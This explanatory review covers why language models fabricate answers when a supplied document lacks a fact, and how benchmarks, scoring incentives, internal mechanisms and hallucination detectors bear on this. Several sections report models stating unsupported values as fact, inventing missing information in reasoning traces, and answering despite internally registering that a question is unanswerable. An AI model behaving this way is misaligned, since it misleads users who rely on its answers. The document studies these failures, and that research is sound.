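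This result depends on the strong assumption that the prompt does not change the balance between the two associations. That nearly assumes the conclusion, since a model that read the prompt well would shift the balance. Hu and colleagues also could not measure how common the associations were in the companies' training data. Their results did not support a simpler idea, that models just prefer famous names. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.30% of the questions, but every model setting had a lower error rate on those questions than on the others.

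A second set of 500 questions is closer to the task of answering from a document, because the prompt contains the information that should decide the answer. In one question, a tester is waiting to check a utility trailer's brakes, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk without it. A model chose walking. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. A model could make a similar mistake on the Norvale question by relying on a familiar association between a company and its home region and giving too little weight to the instruction to answer from the document. Neither set tests this, because every question had two options, one of them correct, and no way to abstain.

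### Rules learned in training

A model may also have learned the missing premise itself. "Companies expand close to their existing plants" is a soft rule, which often holds but has many exceptions. A model could learn it from many examples without ever seeing it stated.

In *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025), Huang, Zhu and colleagues showed how readily this can happen. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, training them further on a small set of new texts. The texts gave two facts about some invented people, such as that they lived in Paris and spoke French, but gave only the city for others. The models then had to predict the others' language.

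The models learned this sensible rule well, but they also learned arbitrary ones, such as that people who live in a certain country write code in Java. Huang and colleagues ranked ten candidate answers by the probability the model gave them, with 0 as the top rank. For real pairs of cities and languages, the correct answer had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13. For the four made-up rules, the averages ranged from 0.15 to 4.55.

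Random ordering would give an average rank of 4.5. A model that had learned only the class of the answer, such as "a programming language", would average about 2, because five of the ten candidates belonged to that class. Of the 20 results for made-up rules, 17 were better than 2 and 10 were better than 1, so the models usually learned something about the specific rule, though often imperfectly. As few as four training examples for each pairing could be enough.

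The researchers explain this with a mathematical analysis of a much simpler, one-layer model. Standard training favours solutions with a small nuclear norm, which roughly means that the model's weights use few separate patterns. Storing one link from Paris to French gives a smaller norm than storing a language for each person. A link from a country to Java gives an equally small norm, so nothing in this tendency favours the rule that makes sense.

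### Do models over-apply such rules?

If a developer trains a model on soft rules deliberately, it may start using them where they don't belong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Knowledge*, extracted rules from a knowledge graph, a large database of facts such as "Plato wrote *The Republic*". One rule infers people's citizenship from the country of the city where they were born. They kept a two-step rule if

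$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{cases where the conditions and the conclusion hold}}{\text{cases where the conditions hold}} > 0.6.$$

A rule could therefore fail in almost 40% of cases and still qualify. They then joined rules into longer ones, which can hold even less often. If two rules each hold 60% of the time and their failures are independent, both hold in $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ of cases.

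One of the training examples shows a model how to derive a value that isn't stated. The question is which country an invented person, Liose, might be from. The worked answer first tries a rule based on where Liose was educated, but that fact is missing. It then uses the birthplace of Liose's spouse, which is in the country Vevegde, to conclude that Liose is plausibly a citizen of Vevegde. Many of the questions are similarly hedged, asking only what "may" or "might" be true. A model that learned the rule but not the caution would state as fact that Liose is from Vevegde.

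Zhang and colleagues report that after the basic version of this training, models tended to rely on the rules they had learned even without the supporting facts. They call this rule overfitting. The published numbers support it only indirectly. Accuracy was usually higher for questions that used familiar rules than for questions that needed new ones, but the gap was under 5 percentage points in all six comparisons and slightly reversed in one. Choosing an unsuitable rule accounted for 34.78% of the errors on familiar rules and 63.15% on new ones. A model can struggle with a new kind of question without over-applying an old rule, so a direct test would have to remove a fact that a rule needs and count how often the model uses the rule anyway.

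Their remedy was to train on worked examples that drop a rule when a supporting fact is missing and then try another. The best accuracy on new rules rose from 17.41% to 21.56% for Mistral 7B and from 16.42% to 21.39% for Llama-3 8B. But every worked example ends with an answer, so a model trained this way learns to replace a rule that fails, not to abstain when no rule is good enough. For the Norvale question, it might drop the premise about contractors and adopt the one about sister plants instead.

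### Telling the sources apart

A model can derive a value from a feature of the context, from world knowledge about the target entity, or from a learned rule. Asking the model which one it used would not reliably identify the source, because its explanation may not reflect how it produced the value. An experiment could distinguish these sources by changing the document.

Suppose that a real company has plants in Leeds and Bradford and a contractor in Hull, and that a model strongly associates the company with Yorkshire. The document does not state where its next plant will be, but the model answers "Yorkshire". Each source predicts a different pattern of answers when the researchers change the text:

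| Change to the document | Context feature | Knowledge of the company | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the company an invented name | Yorkshire | No longer Yorkshire | Yorkshire |
| Mention the three cities only in an unrelated sentence about the weather | Yorkshire | Yorkshire | No longer Yorkshire |
| Replace the cities with Glasgow, Dundee and Aberdeen | Scotland | Yorkshire | Scotland |

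The first change adapts a method from *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, which replaced names with other names or with labels such as "location X" to reduce the influence of memory. The second resembles the irrelevant sentences that Cheng and colleagues used. The model needs general geography in every row, since it could not infer Yorkshire from Leeds without knowing where Leeds is. The middle column refers only to what the model remembers about the company.

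Fine-tuning would give a stronger test of the learned rule. Following Huang and colleagues, researchers could train one copy of a model on text about invented companies that always build their plants in their auditor's county, and leave another copy unchanged. Both copies would then answer questions about new documents that give the auditor's city but not the plant's location. If the trained copy answered with the auditor's county much more often, the rule would be the cause of the difference. All of these tests should allow the model to reply that the document does not give the location.

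Real results would probably be mixed. Suppose a model answers "Yorkshire" in 60% of runs with the original document, 50% after the company gets an invented name, and 25% after the cities move to the sentence about the weather. The drops of 10 and 35 points suggest that the rule matters more than memory of the company. But they would not measure each source's full effect, because when both sources lead to "Yorkshire", removing one may leave the answer unchanged.

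## Why does the model answer when the document is silent?

A model that has "Hull" or "Yorkshire" as a candidate answer can still abstain. The error occurs only if the model also ranks that answer above a reply that the document does not give the location.

### Questions written to have no answer

Early reading tests could not detect this preference because the text always contained the answer. A system could do well by picking the words that seemed most related to the question, without checking that they answered it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) therefore added 53,775 unanswerable questions to SQuAD, a popular test. Paid online workers wrote them for paragraphs already in the test. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, which had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asked for.

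One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the treaty's name, which the paragraph does not give. The plausible wrong answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act", a name taken from another law in the same paragraph.

The best system scored 66.3 out of 100 on the new version, SQuAD 2.0, while the same design scored 85.8 on the old version. On SQuAD 2.0, people scored 89.5, and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. When systems or people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the one the question's writer had in mind.

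Those plausible answers seem to make the test much harder. Rajpurkar and colleagues also trained and tested the systems on unanswerable questions that software generated, either by pairing a question with a different paragraph or by swapping words in the question. The best system scored 83.0 and 89.6 on these two sets, but only 67.6 on a comparable part of SQuAD 2.0.

Only some of the questions resemble the Norvale one. The researchers checked a sample of 100 by hand and found that 24 asked for something the paragraph didn't imply. Most of the others changed a detail, for example by replacing a word with its opposite, and seven were answerable.

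Scores soon rose, and by 2019 a system built on BERT, an early language model, had reached 83, according to *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021). The system's developers had trained it on extra unanswerable questions, so its score shows that a system can learn this test but doesn't show that a general assistant will abstain. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues found in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was only modestly better than chance at distinguishing SQuAD 2.0's answerable questions from its unanswerable ones.

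### When the context is insufficient

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, tested larger models. They define a context $C$ as sufficient for a question $Q$ if

$$\exists A' \text{ such that } A' \text{ is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given the information in } C.$$

Applying this definition does not require knowing the correct answer. Although the definition uses the word "plausible", it excludes "Yorkshire" because it also requires the context to provide a definitive answer and does not allow a reader to infer connections that the context lacks.

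Their example is nearly the same as the Norvale case. A text stating that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it adds the missing premise, that Bob's mother is Alice and all of Alice's children were born in New York.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult questions by hand. The context was sufficient for 63 of them and insufficient for 52, although it often contained closely related information. These are the results for five models:

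| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Correct, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 9.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 9.6% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 7.7% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 9.6% | 55.8% |

Claude rarely gave a wrong answer when the context was sufficient, but it answered more than a third of the questions incorrectly when the context was insufficient. GPT-4o's error rate hardly changed between the two cases.

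A correct answer from an insufficient context is true but unsupported. The combined rate of correct and wrong answers therefore estimates $P(V \mid M)$, the probability that a model gives a definite value when the document lacks the fact. This estimate ranges from 27% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures for 2024 models are rough because each question counts for almost two percentage points. The researchers also did not check how many of the values came from related entities.

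Supplying text made models abstain less. Claude abstained on 84.1% of questions without text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident. Part of the drop is desirable, though, because many of the texts contained the answer.

Guessing from an insufficient context often worked. On three larger sets of questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were right between 33% and 61% of the time when an automatic judge had labelled the context insufficient. Some correct answers came from memory, some were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and others required an inference. For example, one question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text described this as a video game and named Walt Disney as the voice of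 Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series. A model that abstained in all such cases would lose many points on an ordinary test.

### Does reasoning training weaken abstention?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models were worse at noticing a missing fact when they worked through a problem before answering. The study gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that the models should not have answered definitively. The category closest to the Norvale question is "underspecified context", where the supplied text lacks a key detail. Other categories include questions with false premises and questions whose answers nobody knows.

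One experiment compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, to isolate the effect of reasoning training. The first was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, and the second was s1.1, based on Qwen 2.5 32B. Reasoning training made the models abstain 24% less on average when they should have, even though it made s1.1 more accurate on answerable questions.

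Some of the tests used math and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. The models often made up the missing information and then solved the problem. When allowed a longer reasoning trace, s1.1 answered more accurately, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. The models expressed doubt more often in their traces than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar gap, in which reasoning models register internally that a problem cannot be solved but fail to abstain.

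The evidence on newer models is mixed and mostly indirect. Kirichenko and colleagues got mixed results when they varied how much OpenAI's o1 reasoned. In OpenAI's article about their research, Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning, but that claim covers hallucinations in general, not just answers to unanswerable questions.

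*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions without a source document. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Reasoning training therefore doesn't necessarily stop a model from abstaining, and the 24% figure is best treated as a result about two open models from early 2025. Testing whether that result holds for a current model would require two versions that differ only in reasoning training.

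Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Training on example conversations made the model better at abstaining in most categories, but much worse when the context lacked a detail. They suggest that the training examples included too few such cases. A later stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify, also weakened abstention.

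### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because of how developers score them. Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. They examined ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its guidelines could rate "I don't know" below a passable answer that contained hallucinations. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so their choices tend to favour models that guess.

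Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, while a right answer earns 1 and an abstention 0. If $p$ is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. With the earlier estimate of 0.7 for Yorkshire, the results are:

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty | Expected score for "Yorkshire" | Better choice |
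|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $+0.7$ | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | $0.7 - 0.3 \times 1 = +0.4$ | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$ | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | $0.7 - 0.3 \times 9 = -2.0$ | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2. The 2026 version has 3.)

This calculation assumes that the grader checks where Norvale actually builds the plant. If the grader instead checks what the document states, "Yorkshire" is always wrong, so answering earns no points and loses some if wrong answers are penalized. The incentive to answer "Yorkshire" therefore comes from tests that reward true answers, and it affects questions about documents only if the model carries over the habit of guessing from those tests.

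SQuAD 2.0 has better incentives, because it awards a point for abstaining on an unanswerable question. Let $u$ be the probability that the paragraph lacks the answer, and $q$ the probability that the model finds the answer if it is there. Abstaining earns $u$ points on average and answering earns $(1-u)q$, so abstaining is better when

$$u > \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

For $q = 0.9$, the model should abstain once $u$ exceeds about 0.47.

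Kalai and colleagues point out that when a model uses a search tool and doesn't find the answer, ordinary scoring still rewards it for guessing. The same is true when a user supplies a document that lacks the fact.

### How well does scoring explain the error?

Hallucinations begin before developers score a finished model. Kalai and colleagues trace them to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model's rate of invalid output is at least roughly twice its error rate at judging whether statements are valid. If 20% of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, appear only once in the training text, a newly pretrained model should get at least 20% of such facts wrong. They use the scoring argument to explain why later training does not remove these errors. The pretraining result concerns facts that a model could have learned,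 but no training text contains the location of Norvale's third plant.

Some tests already penalize hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that these are too few to offset the many that reward guessing, so the main tests must change. Any particular penalty is somewhat arbitrary, since the harm from a wrong answer depends on the user and the task. They therefore propose stating the penalty in each question. A good model could then guess when mistakes carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

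Their 2026 experiment shows that models can remain overconfident even when the prompt states the penalty for wrong answers. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions and described the scoring in the prompt. The models abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, but at thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored worse than if they had abstained on every question.

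A defender of the scoring argument could reasonably say that an instruction cannot undo habits from training. The best evidence would then have to come from changing the training itself. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding "I don't know" during training can significantly reduce wrong answers. This shows that rewards can change how often a model guesses, but not that ordinary scoring is the main reason models guess now.

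The Tülu result suggests another cause for questions about documents. The model became much less likely to abstain when the context was incomplete while it was learning to imitate example conversations, before the stage that rewarded verified answers. Having too few examples where the assistant says a fact is missing may therefore matter as much as scoring. Developers could still have chosen those examples with test scores in mind.

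Reward models, which are separate models that rate answers during training, may also add to the pressure to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if reward models score detailed, confident answers higher, training will produce more fabrications. "The third plant will be in Leeds" sounds more confident than saying that the document doesn't give the location. But none of these incentives explains why the model would answer Leeds rather than Lisbon, which depends on the candidates the document provides.

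### The push to answer inside a model

Nguyen and colleagues looked inside ten open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, for the choice between answering and abstaining. They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions that require several documents, and a set of questions with no definitive answer. In the second set, the unanswerable questions were missing one document.

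For the first token of each reply, the researchers subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know", from the highest score among all other tokens:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}.$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model leans towards answering. Its sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

On average, $\Delta$ was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model. But given one answerable and one unanswerable question, $\Delta$ would be lower for the unanswerable one about 81% of the time. The models therefore had some information about which questions were unanswerable, even when they answered them.

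Each attention head and MLP layer adds to $\Delta$ or subtracts from it. Nguyen and colleagues found that a small group of these components, typically about 5%, strongly influenced whether the model answered or abstained. The components that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promoted abstaining. When a model wrongly answered, the later components were usually too weak to outweigh the earlier ones.

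Strengthening the abstaining components up to threefold cut the rate of wrongly answering from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate of wrongly abstaining from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even multiplying their output by 1,000 did not stop the model from sometimes answering when it should have abstained. By contrast, greatly strengthening the answering components almost eliminated wrong abstentions.

Before any intervention, the models were about as likely to abstain wrongly as to answer wrongly, which suggests that the tendency to answer does not usually outweigh the tendency to abstain. Switching off the answering components mostly turned abstentions into answers, the opposite of what one would expect from their name. Nguyen and colleagues propose that these components also help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

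### Familiar names

In some models, abstaining may be the default. In their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found units that favour a "can't answer" reply and are active by default when a user asks a question. Other units, labelled "known answer", respond to familiar names and suppress the "can't answer" units. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but abstained when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the "known answer" units for Batkin, the model said that he played chess.

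This mechanism can fail when a model recognizes a name but does not know the fact the user wants. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he didn't write. The familiar name probably suppressed the default reply even though the model could not recall a suitable paper.

A document might have a similar effect by making Norvale familiar. After several paragraphs about the company, the model has plenty of information and lacks only the plant's location. But the prompts about Jordan, Batkin and Karpathy contained no document, so they show the effect only for names familiar from training. Nguyen and colleagues used documents but did not vary how familiar the entities were.

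Prakash and colleagues' experiment with the missing character Bob comes closer, because copying in information that came only from a story stopped Llama-3-70B from abstaining. However, that information also let the model find a drink, whereas the Norvale text contains no location to find.

A direct test could use documents of equal length that mention an invented company once, five times or twenty times without giving its location. If the "can't answer" units became less active and the model abstained less often as the mentions increased, the company's familiarity from the document would be a likely cause of the model's answers. Artificially restoring the units' activity should then make the model abstain again.

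### Pressure from the request

A question can also discourage abstention by presupposing that the document gives the answer, as "Where will the third plant be?" does. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often accepted false premises instead of correcting them. The reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on two sets of false-premise questions, though not overall. In the Norvale question, the false premise is about the document, so the model would have to check what the document states.

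A user can add pressure by demanding a confident answer. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave GPT-4o-mini ten unanswerable questions with such a demand, and it answered five. It answered three of another ten, which came with related text but no demand. The overall results imply that it answered one of a third set of ten basic unanswerable questions, some of which came with no text. We would expect this order if related text and pressure both encourage guessing. But the gaps are only two questions each, the three sets contained different questions, and the model is old.

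The required answer format may also lead a model to answer when it should abstain. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday as a day and month, but only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The prompt allowed the model to abstain, but the format had no place for "I don't know". Repeating the test with full-sentence answers allowed would help show whether the format contributed.

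A form can make abstention impossible. Some software restricts a model's output by blocking every token that does not fit a template. Suppose a model answering the Norvale question would abstain with probability 0.80 and otherwise answer "Leeds" (0.10), "Hull" (0.06) or "Yorkshire" (0.04). These numbers are invented. If the form accepts only a place name, and we treat each reply as a single choice, the software removes the abstention and rescales the rest:

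$$P(\text{Leeds}) = \frac{0.10}{0.20} = 0.5, \quad P(\text{Hull}) = \frac{0.06}{0.20} = 0.3, \quad P(\text{Yorkshire}) = \frac{0.04}{0.20} = 0.2.$$

A model that would have abstained four times out of five now always gives a location.

A model can write "not stated" in a required field that accepts any text, but it has to supply a value if the field accepts only a date or a city from a fixed list. Even an optional field may encourage a guess, because its label names a particular kind of value. Such labels could have contributed to the unsupported birth date and birthplace in the OpenSanctions record.

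## How can a reader or a program find the error?

A reader who skims the Norvale document is likely to accept the answer "Hull", because the document says that a contractor from Hull will build the third plant. To find the error, the reader has to check whether the document places the plant itself in Hull or only the contractor.

### A check by hand

The reader should first write the answer as a full sentence, such as "Norvale's third plant will be in Hull". The check then has five steps:

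1. Search the document for the value.
2. If the value is absent, look for other words that entail it.
3. If it is present, read the sentence around it and note which entity it belongs to.
4. Name any premise that the answer needs and the document does not supply.
5. Ask whether everything in the document could be true and the answer false.

| Step | Leeds | Hull | Yorkshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the value in the document? | Yes | Yes | No |
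| 2. If not, do other words entail it? | | | Only for the existing plants |
| 3. If so, which entity has it? | An existing plant | Harrow Civil | |
| 4. What premise is missing? | Companies put new plants in cities where they already have one | Contractors build near their own offices | A company puts a new plant in the same region as its other plants and its contractor |
| 5. Could the document be true and the answer false? | Yes, if the plant is in Sheffield | Yes, if the plant is in Sheffield | Yes, if the plant is in Sunderland |

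Step 5 alone is enough to reject all three answers. The earlier steps are still useful because a plausible answer makes the alternatives harder to imagine, and step 3 gives the reader a sentence to point to. The answer "2028" for the opening year passes, because the document gives that year for the third plant and the answer needs no further premise.

In step 5, the reader may still use undisputed common knowledge, such as the fact that Leeds is in Yorkshire, so the claim "Norvale's existing plants are in Yorkshire" passes.

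In a long document, the reader should also search for the target entity and read every sentence about it, including those that call it "the new factory" or "it". If none of them gives a location, the model should have abstained.

*Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* describes a model that extracted clues from medical interview notes. It sometimes inferred that a patient had received a psychiatric diagnosis or treatment when the note described only persistent symptoms. Step 2 catches this error, because people can have symptoms for years without seeing a doctor. The notes did not confirm something in 30.2% of the clues from Korean notes and 13.4% of those from English translations. These figures also include other faults, such as translating "mother" as "grandmother".

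In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a summary of a simulated patient record attributed a larger dose of diabetes medication to "worsening control". The missing premise is that doctors raise a dose because the illness is getting worse. A clinician who checked the full record found a different reason: the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and the repeat blood test had not yet taken place. This is strictly a misreading, because the record gave the real reason, but the false reason looks like an inference from the dose increase.

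### What a text search misses

A program can easily do step 1. It would flag "Yorkshire", which is absent from the Norvale text, and pass "Leeds" and "Hull". A text search can therefore catch derived values but not transferred ones. It also flags supported answers worded differently from the document.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* searched 29,616 summaries for any of 54 medical terms that did not appear in the source record. Four models had summarized 617 care records, each in a male and a female version, under six length limits. The search found 18 cases, or about one per 1,600 summaries.

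That rate is reassuring only for terms that do not appear in the record. Suppose a record mentions that a woman's mother had dementia, and the summary attributes the dementia to the woman herself. The search misses the error because both texts contain "dementia".

A model can also take a number from the source and apply it to the wrong thing. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) reproduces a passage about the University of Mississippi, where about 55% of undergraduates come from Mississippi. A model's summary of the passage describes "a student body that is 55% undergraduate".

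Requiring a quotation does not solve the problem. A model that answered "Hull" could quote "Harrow Civil, a contractor based in Hull, will build it." The quotation mentions the contractor, the city and the plant, and a program that compares it with the document will confirm every word. A better test is to hide the answer and ask what is in Hull, according to the quotation. The only supported reply is Harrow Civil.

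### How detectors work

A detector has to judge the relation between the answer and the document, not just compare words. Many detectors compute a score for a claim $c$ and a document $D$,

$$s = P(\text{supported} \mid D, c),$$

and flag the claim if $s$ falls below a chosen threshold. Huang and Lane compared several kinds of detector.

**Entailment classifiers** judge a whole sentence. One of them, MiniCheck, predicts whether a document supports a given sentence. For part of its training data, its developers took real documents and their summaries, then deleted sentences from a document so that it no longer supported its summary. The resulting examples resemble the Norvale case, in which the document lacks the one sentence that would settle the question.

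AlignScore, another classifier, splits a long document into chunks, scores the claim against each chunk and combines the scores. This could cause errors when two sentences that together state a fact fall in different chunks. In the Norvale text, "it" in the last sentence means the third plant, which only the previous sentence mentions. A chunk that began with the last sentence would not show what Harrow Civil is going to build.

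**Span labellers** mark the unsupported words. LettuceDetect reads the document, question and answer together and labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. In "Harrow Civil will build the third plant, which will be in Hull", it should mark only the location, whereas a sentence classifier can only reject the whole sentence. Its developers trained it on RAGTruth, the collection of human-marked answers described earlier. Niu and colleagues, who made RAGTruth, also trained a Llama model to write out the unsupported words.

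**Prompted models** are general models that receive the document, the answer and an instruction to list anything unsupported. They need no special training.

A trained detector may struggle with errors unlike those in its training data. PsiloQA, another span labeller, uses wrong answers collected by asking models questions without giving them any text. Those answers could be inventions or faulty memories, but not values transferred from a document, because the models had not seen one. RAGTruth should prepare a detector better for this error, since its answers came from models that had a source text.

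### The instruction decides the verdict

The wording of a prompt can determine whether a detector accepts "Yorkshire". One prompt in *FaithLens* allows a statement that is not explicit in the document if the document "strongly implied" it. A detector using that prompt could reasonably conclude that two plants and a contractor in Yorkshire strongly imply that a third plant is there too.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter prompt, which rejects an answer that "provides new information beyond the content provided". This rule should reject "Yorkshire", but a detector that applied it literally would also reject "Norvale's existing plants are in Yorkshire", which a reader should accept.

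The strict prompt also has a gap, because it accepts any answer that the document supports, even one that is irrelevant to the question. Suppose a user asks where the third plant will be, and the model replies, "Harrow Civil, which is based in Hull, will build it." The document supports both claims, so the reply passes, but many readers will conclude that the plant will be in Hull. The detector would also have to check whether the reply answers the question or openly abstains.

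A better instruction would allow the same common knowledge as the manual check, but tell the detector to reject any claim that could be false even if the document is true. A developer should still test this wording on labelled examples, including some about related entities.

Differences between prompts also make detectors harder to compare. *FaithLens* introduces an 8-billion-parameter detector that gives a verdict and an explanation. Its developers first trained it on a larger model's explanations, keeping only those that came with correct verdicts and passed other quality checks. They then rewarded it for correct verdicts and for explanations that helped an untrained Llama model reach the right verdict.

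They tested it on 12 datasets, using macro-F1, which averages the scores for supported and unsupported claims so that the more common class does not dominate:

| Detector | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 |
| AlignScore | 75.6 |

Checking about 1,200 examples cost \$0.10 with FaithLens and \$15.30 with GPT-5.2, so the small detector is attractive for checking large numbers of answers. But its 0.3-point lead over GPT-5.2 is weak evidence that it detects errors better. The general models received the "strongly implied" prompt, while FaithLens was told that the document must substantiate all the information in a claim, and these instructions could produce different verdicts on the same inference.

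Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's average from 76.1 to 82.5 and that of OpenAI's o1 from 76.8 to 85.1. The researchers did not report this test for GPT-5.2, which might well have overtaken FaithLens with the same examples.

One of their examples resembles a transferred value. The claim was that two US laws, the Lanham Act and the FTC Act, both prohibit deceptive advertising. The document covered the FTC Act but never mentioned the Lanham Act. FaithLens rejected the claim, and its explanation was that the document named several other laws but not that one. GPT-4o and o1 also detected the error, so the example illustrates a useful explanation more than an advantage in detection. The researchers rated explanations only for claims that a detector had judged correctly, so their ratings do not show how convincing an explanation of a wrong verdict would be.

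### How much do detectors find?

The detectors in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* performed poorly on summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca. Huang and Lane's more recent benchmark combines human-marked answers from six datasets into 6,461 examples. It covers six tasks: questions with a supplied text, questions without one, summaries, biographies, translations, and descriptions of structured data such as business records.

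They measured how well each detector's marked words matched the annotators'. Precision, $P$, is the share of the detector's marked words that the annotators also marked. Recall, $R$, is the share of the annotators' marked words that the detector found. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

In the University of Mississippi example, GPT-5-mini marked every word that the annotators had marked, but two thirds of the words it marked were extra. Its precision was 1/3 and its recall was 1, so its F1 score was 0.5.

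The best average across the six tasks was only 0.518. These are some of the results:

| Detector | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries | Average over six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama model trained on RAGTruth | 0.835 | 0.323 | 0.518 |
| GPT-5-mini with reasoning | 0.541 | 0.387 | 0.498 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.695 | 0.307 | 0.482 |
| PsiloQA | 0.053 | 0.225 | 0.239 |

The first and third detectors were trained on RAGTruth, and their scores fell by more than half on *FaithBench*, although the task was still summarization. GPT-5-mini was more consistent across tasks. It also had the highest average score when a detector only had to identify the right sentence, at 0.691, compared with 0.638 for LettuceDetect and 0.632 for MiniCheck.

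PsiloQA scored low because 96% of its training examples contained hallucinations, which led it to mark far too much text when errors were rare. The RAGTruth model marked too little when errors were common.

The task closest to the Norvale question is answering from a supplied text. The RAGTruth model scored 0.865 on it and GPT-5-mini scored 0.603. But all 875 examples came from RAGTruth, so the model trained on that dataset had a large advantage. Annotators marked only about 4% of the words. Judging by the published scores, a detector gets credit for correctly marking nothing, so one that rarely marks anything can do well on this task, and a score of 0.865 does not mean that the model found 86.5% of the errors.

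In one of these examples, a user asked how to reset an HTC phone, and the supplied passages gave two methods and part of a third. The model completed the third with steps that the passages did not contain, such as choosing "Reboot System". GPT-5-mini found 93% of the words that annotators had marked in this answer, but only 53% of the words it flagged were ones the annotators had marked.

Models usually scored higher when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's average score from 0.425 to 0.498 and raised the much smaller Qwen3-4B's from 0.298 to 0.442. Huang and Lane's results include exceptions, although they state that reasoning helped every model on every task. On questions with a supplied text, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 0.670 without reasoning, and the reasoning version scored 0.539.

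### What the detector missed

Exact word matches are a harsh test, since a detector can notice a problem and mark slightly different words. Huang and Lane therefore also counted any overlap. GPT-5-mini with reasoning at least partly found 7,542 of the 10,066 spans that annotators had marked, or 74.9%. Another model, GPT-5.4, sorted the remaining 2,524:

| Type of miss | Share |
|---|---|
| Apparent labelling error | 64% |
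| Overgeneralization | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

Misattribution is the closest category to a transferred value because it includes giving one entity another's facts. It accounts for roughly 177 of the misses, but it also includes other faults, such as citing the wrong passage. The 7% doesn't show how often the detector missed misattributions, since that would require knowing how many it found.

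Derived values are harder to classify. Some would count as unsupported details, but the definition of a labelling error includes cases where the answer makes a "modest inference" that the annotator should have accepted. If GPT-5.4 classed an inference like "Yorkshire" as modest, it would have attributed the error to the annotator rather than the detector. Some of the 64% may therefore be the kind of error that a user wants to find.

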